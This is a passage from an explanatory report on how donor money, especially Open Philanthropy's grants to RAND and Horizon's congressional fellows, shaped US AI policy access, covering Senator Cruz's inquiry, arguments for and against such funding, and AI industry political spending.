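Cruz's September letter to Matheny went well beyond AI. In much of it, he accused RAND of helping the Biden administration censor social media, citing Department of Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation. He also gave an address for whistleblowers. But the information he requested would have answered some of the main questions about RAND's influence. He asked for a detailed account of its role in the order and the names of all employees, fellows and contractors who had advised the government on it before publication. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) shows that he also asked for a list of meetings.

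RAND had until September 27, 2024, to reply. Neither RAND nor the four agencies appear to have published a response, though they may have answered privately. Axios had predicted that a long investigation could follow if Republicans won the Senate that November. They did, and Cruz became the committee's chairman, but he doesn't appear to have published any findings. Trump revoked the order, which left Cruz much less reason to continue. Cruz's office did not respond to questions from the Washington Examiner in April 2026.

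The inquiry therefore neither proved Cruz's claims nor cleared RAND. RAND could still publish the names of the people who worked on the order and say who paid them.

### The case for donor-funded policy staff

The strongest argument for these programs is that the government needs the expertise and has not paid for enough of it. Congress had its own technology advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1974, until Republicans closed it in 1995. Six of the largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to Moran (2026) in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, which works out to more than 350 lobbyists.

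Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's cofounder, said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He hoped that programs like his would one day be "no longer necessary." The argument applies to RAND too. Without its fellows and Horizon's, many lawmakers would get more of their technical advice from AI companies, which have a much more direct financial interest in the rules.

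Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other organizations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional technology fellows. The practice is therefore normal, but that doesn't make every version of it sound. A scientific society with members in many fields has less reason than a donor mainly concerned with catastrophic risk to favor one AI policy.

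Elected officials and senior staff also make the final decisions. A spokesperson for Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose office had a Horizon fellow, said he made "independent decisions" on policy. Senator Todd Young's office said its Horizon fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. But a senator who relies on a fellow to explain a technical bill may not notice what the fellow leaves out. At least two Horizon fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, where senators met researchers and the heads of technology companies.

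Donors also tend to support people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner noted. Matheny had spent years working on technology and security before Open Philanthropy gave RAND anything, so the money is unlikely to have given him his opinions. Even the critics Bordelon interviewed thought most of the people warning about AI catastrophe were sincere. This is a good answer to the charge that donors bought RAND's conclusions, but it doesn't address the complaint about access, because a sincere person with a salary and a Washington office will still be heard more than an equally sincere one without them.

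### Who gets heard

Since 2025, critics have disagreed about whether effective altruists are the AI industry's enemies or its allies. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed public dislike of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). In September 2026, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," and a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology "dangerous."

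Opponents of regulation use these attacks to discredit much wider worries about AI, according to Nolan and Forlini (2026) in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. They cite a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which suggests that the worry extends far beyond people who have received grants from Moskovitz.

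Other critics think the effective altruism movement is too friendly to AI companies. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement was too close to these companies to lead opposition to them. Anthropic's cofounders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth to charity, and *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026), an essay on the movement's own forum, warned that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) could end up distributing some of it. If so, people made rich by an AI company could become the main funders of the groups meant to watch over it.

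If a RAND center tested Anthropic's models with money from Anthropic's founders, RAND would have a more serious conflict than any on record from 2023. The center would depend on the success of the company it was testing, even if the money came through Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz, by contrast, was one outside investor whose fortune came from elsewhere. RAND's current practice of naming donors might not reveal the conflict, since the list would show only Coefficient Giving.

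OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is more than five times the total of Open Philanthropy's first six AI gifts to RAND. The industry donors also openly aimed to elect candidates who favored their policies.

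In 2023, RAND had more access to policymakers than groups with less money did. Raji's allies, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, held a briefing on Capitol Hill that September about AI and civil rights, and one senator attended. By then Alstott had shared his licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff members, and the White House would soon have draft text from RAND. The gifts don't fully explain this difference, because Matheny and Alstott had worked in the White House and already knew whom to call. But the gifts paid for a staff and let them work on AI rules without an agency commissioning the work.
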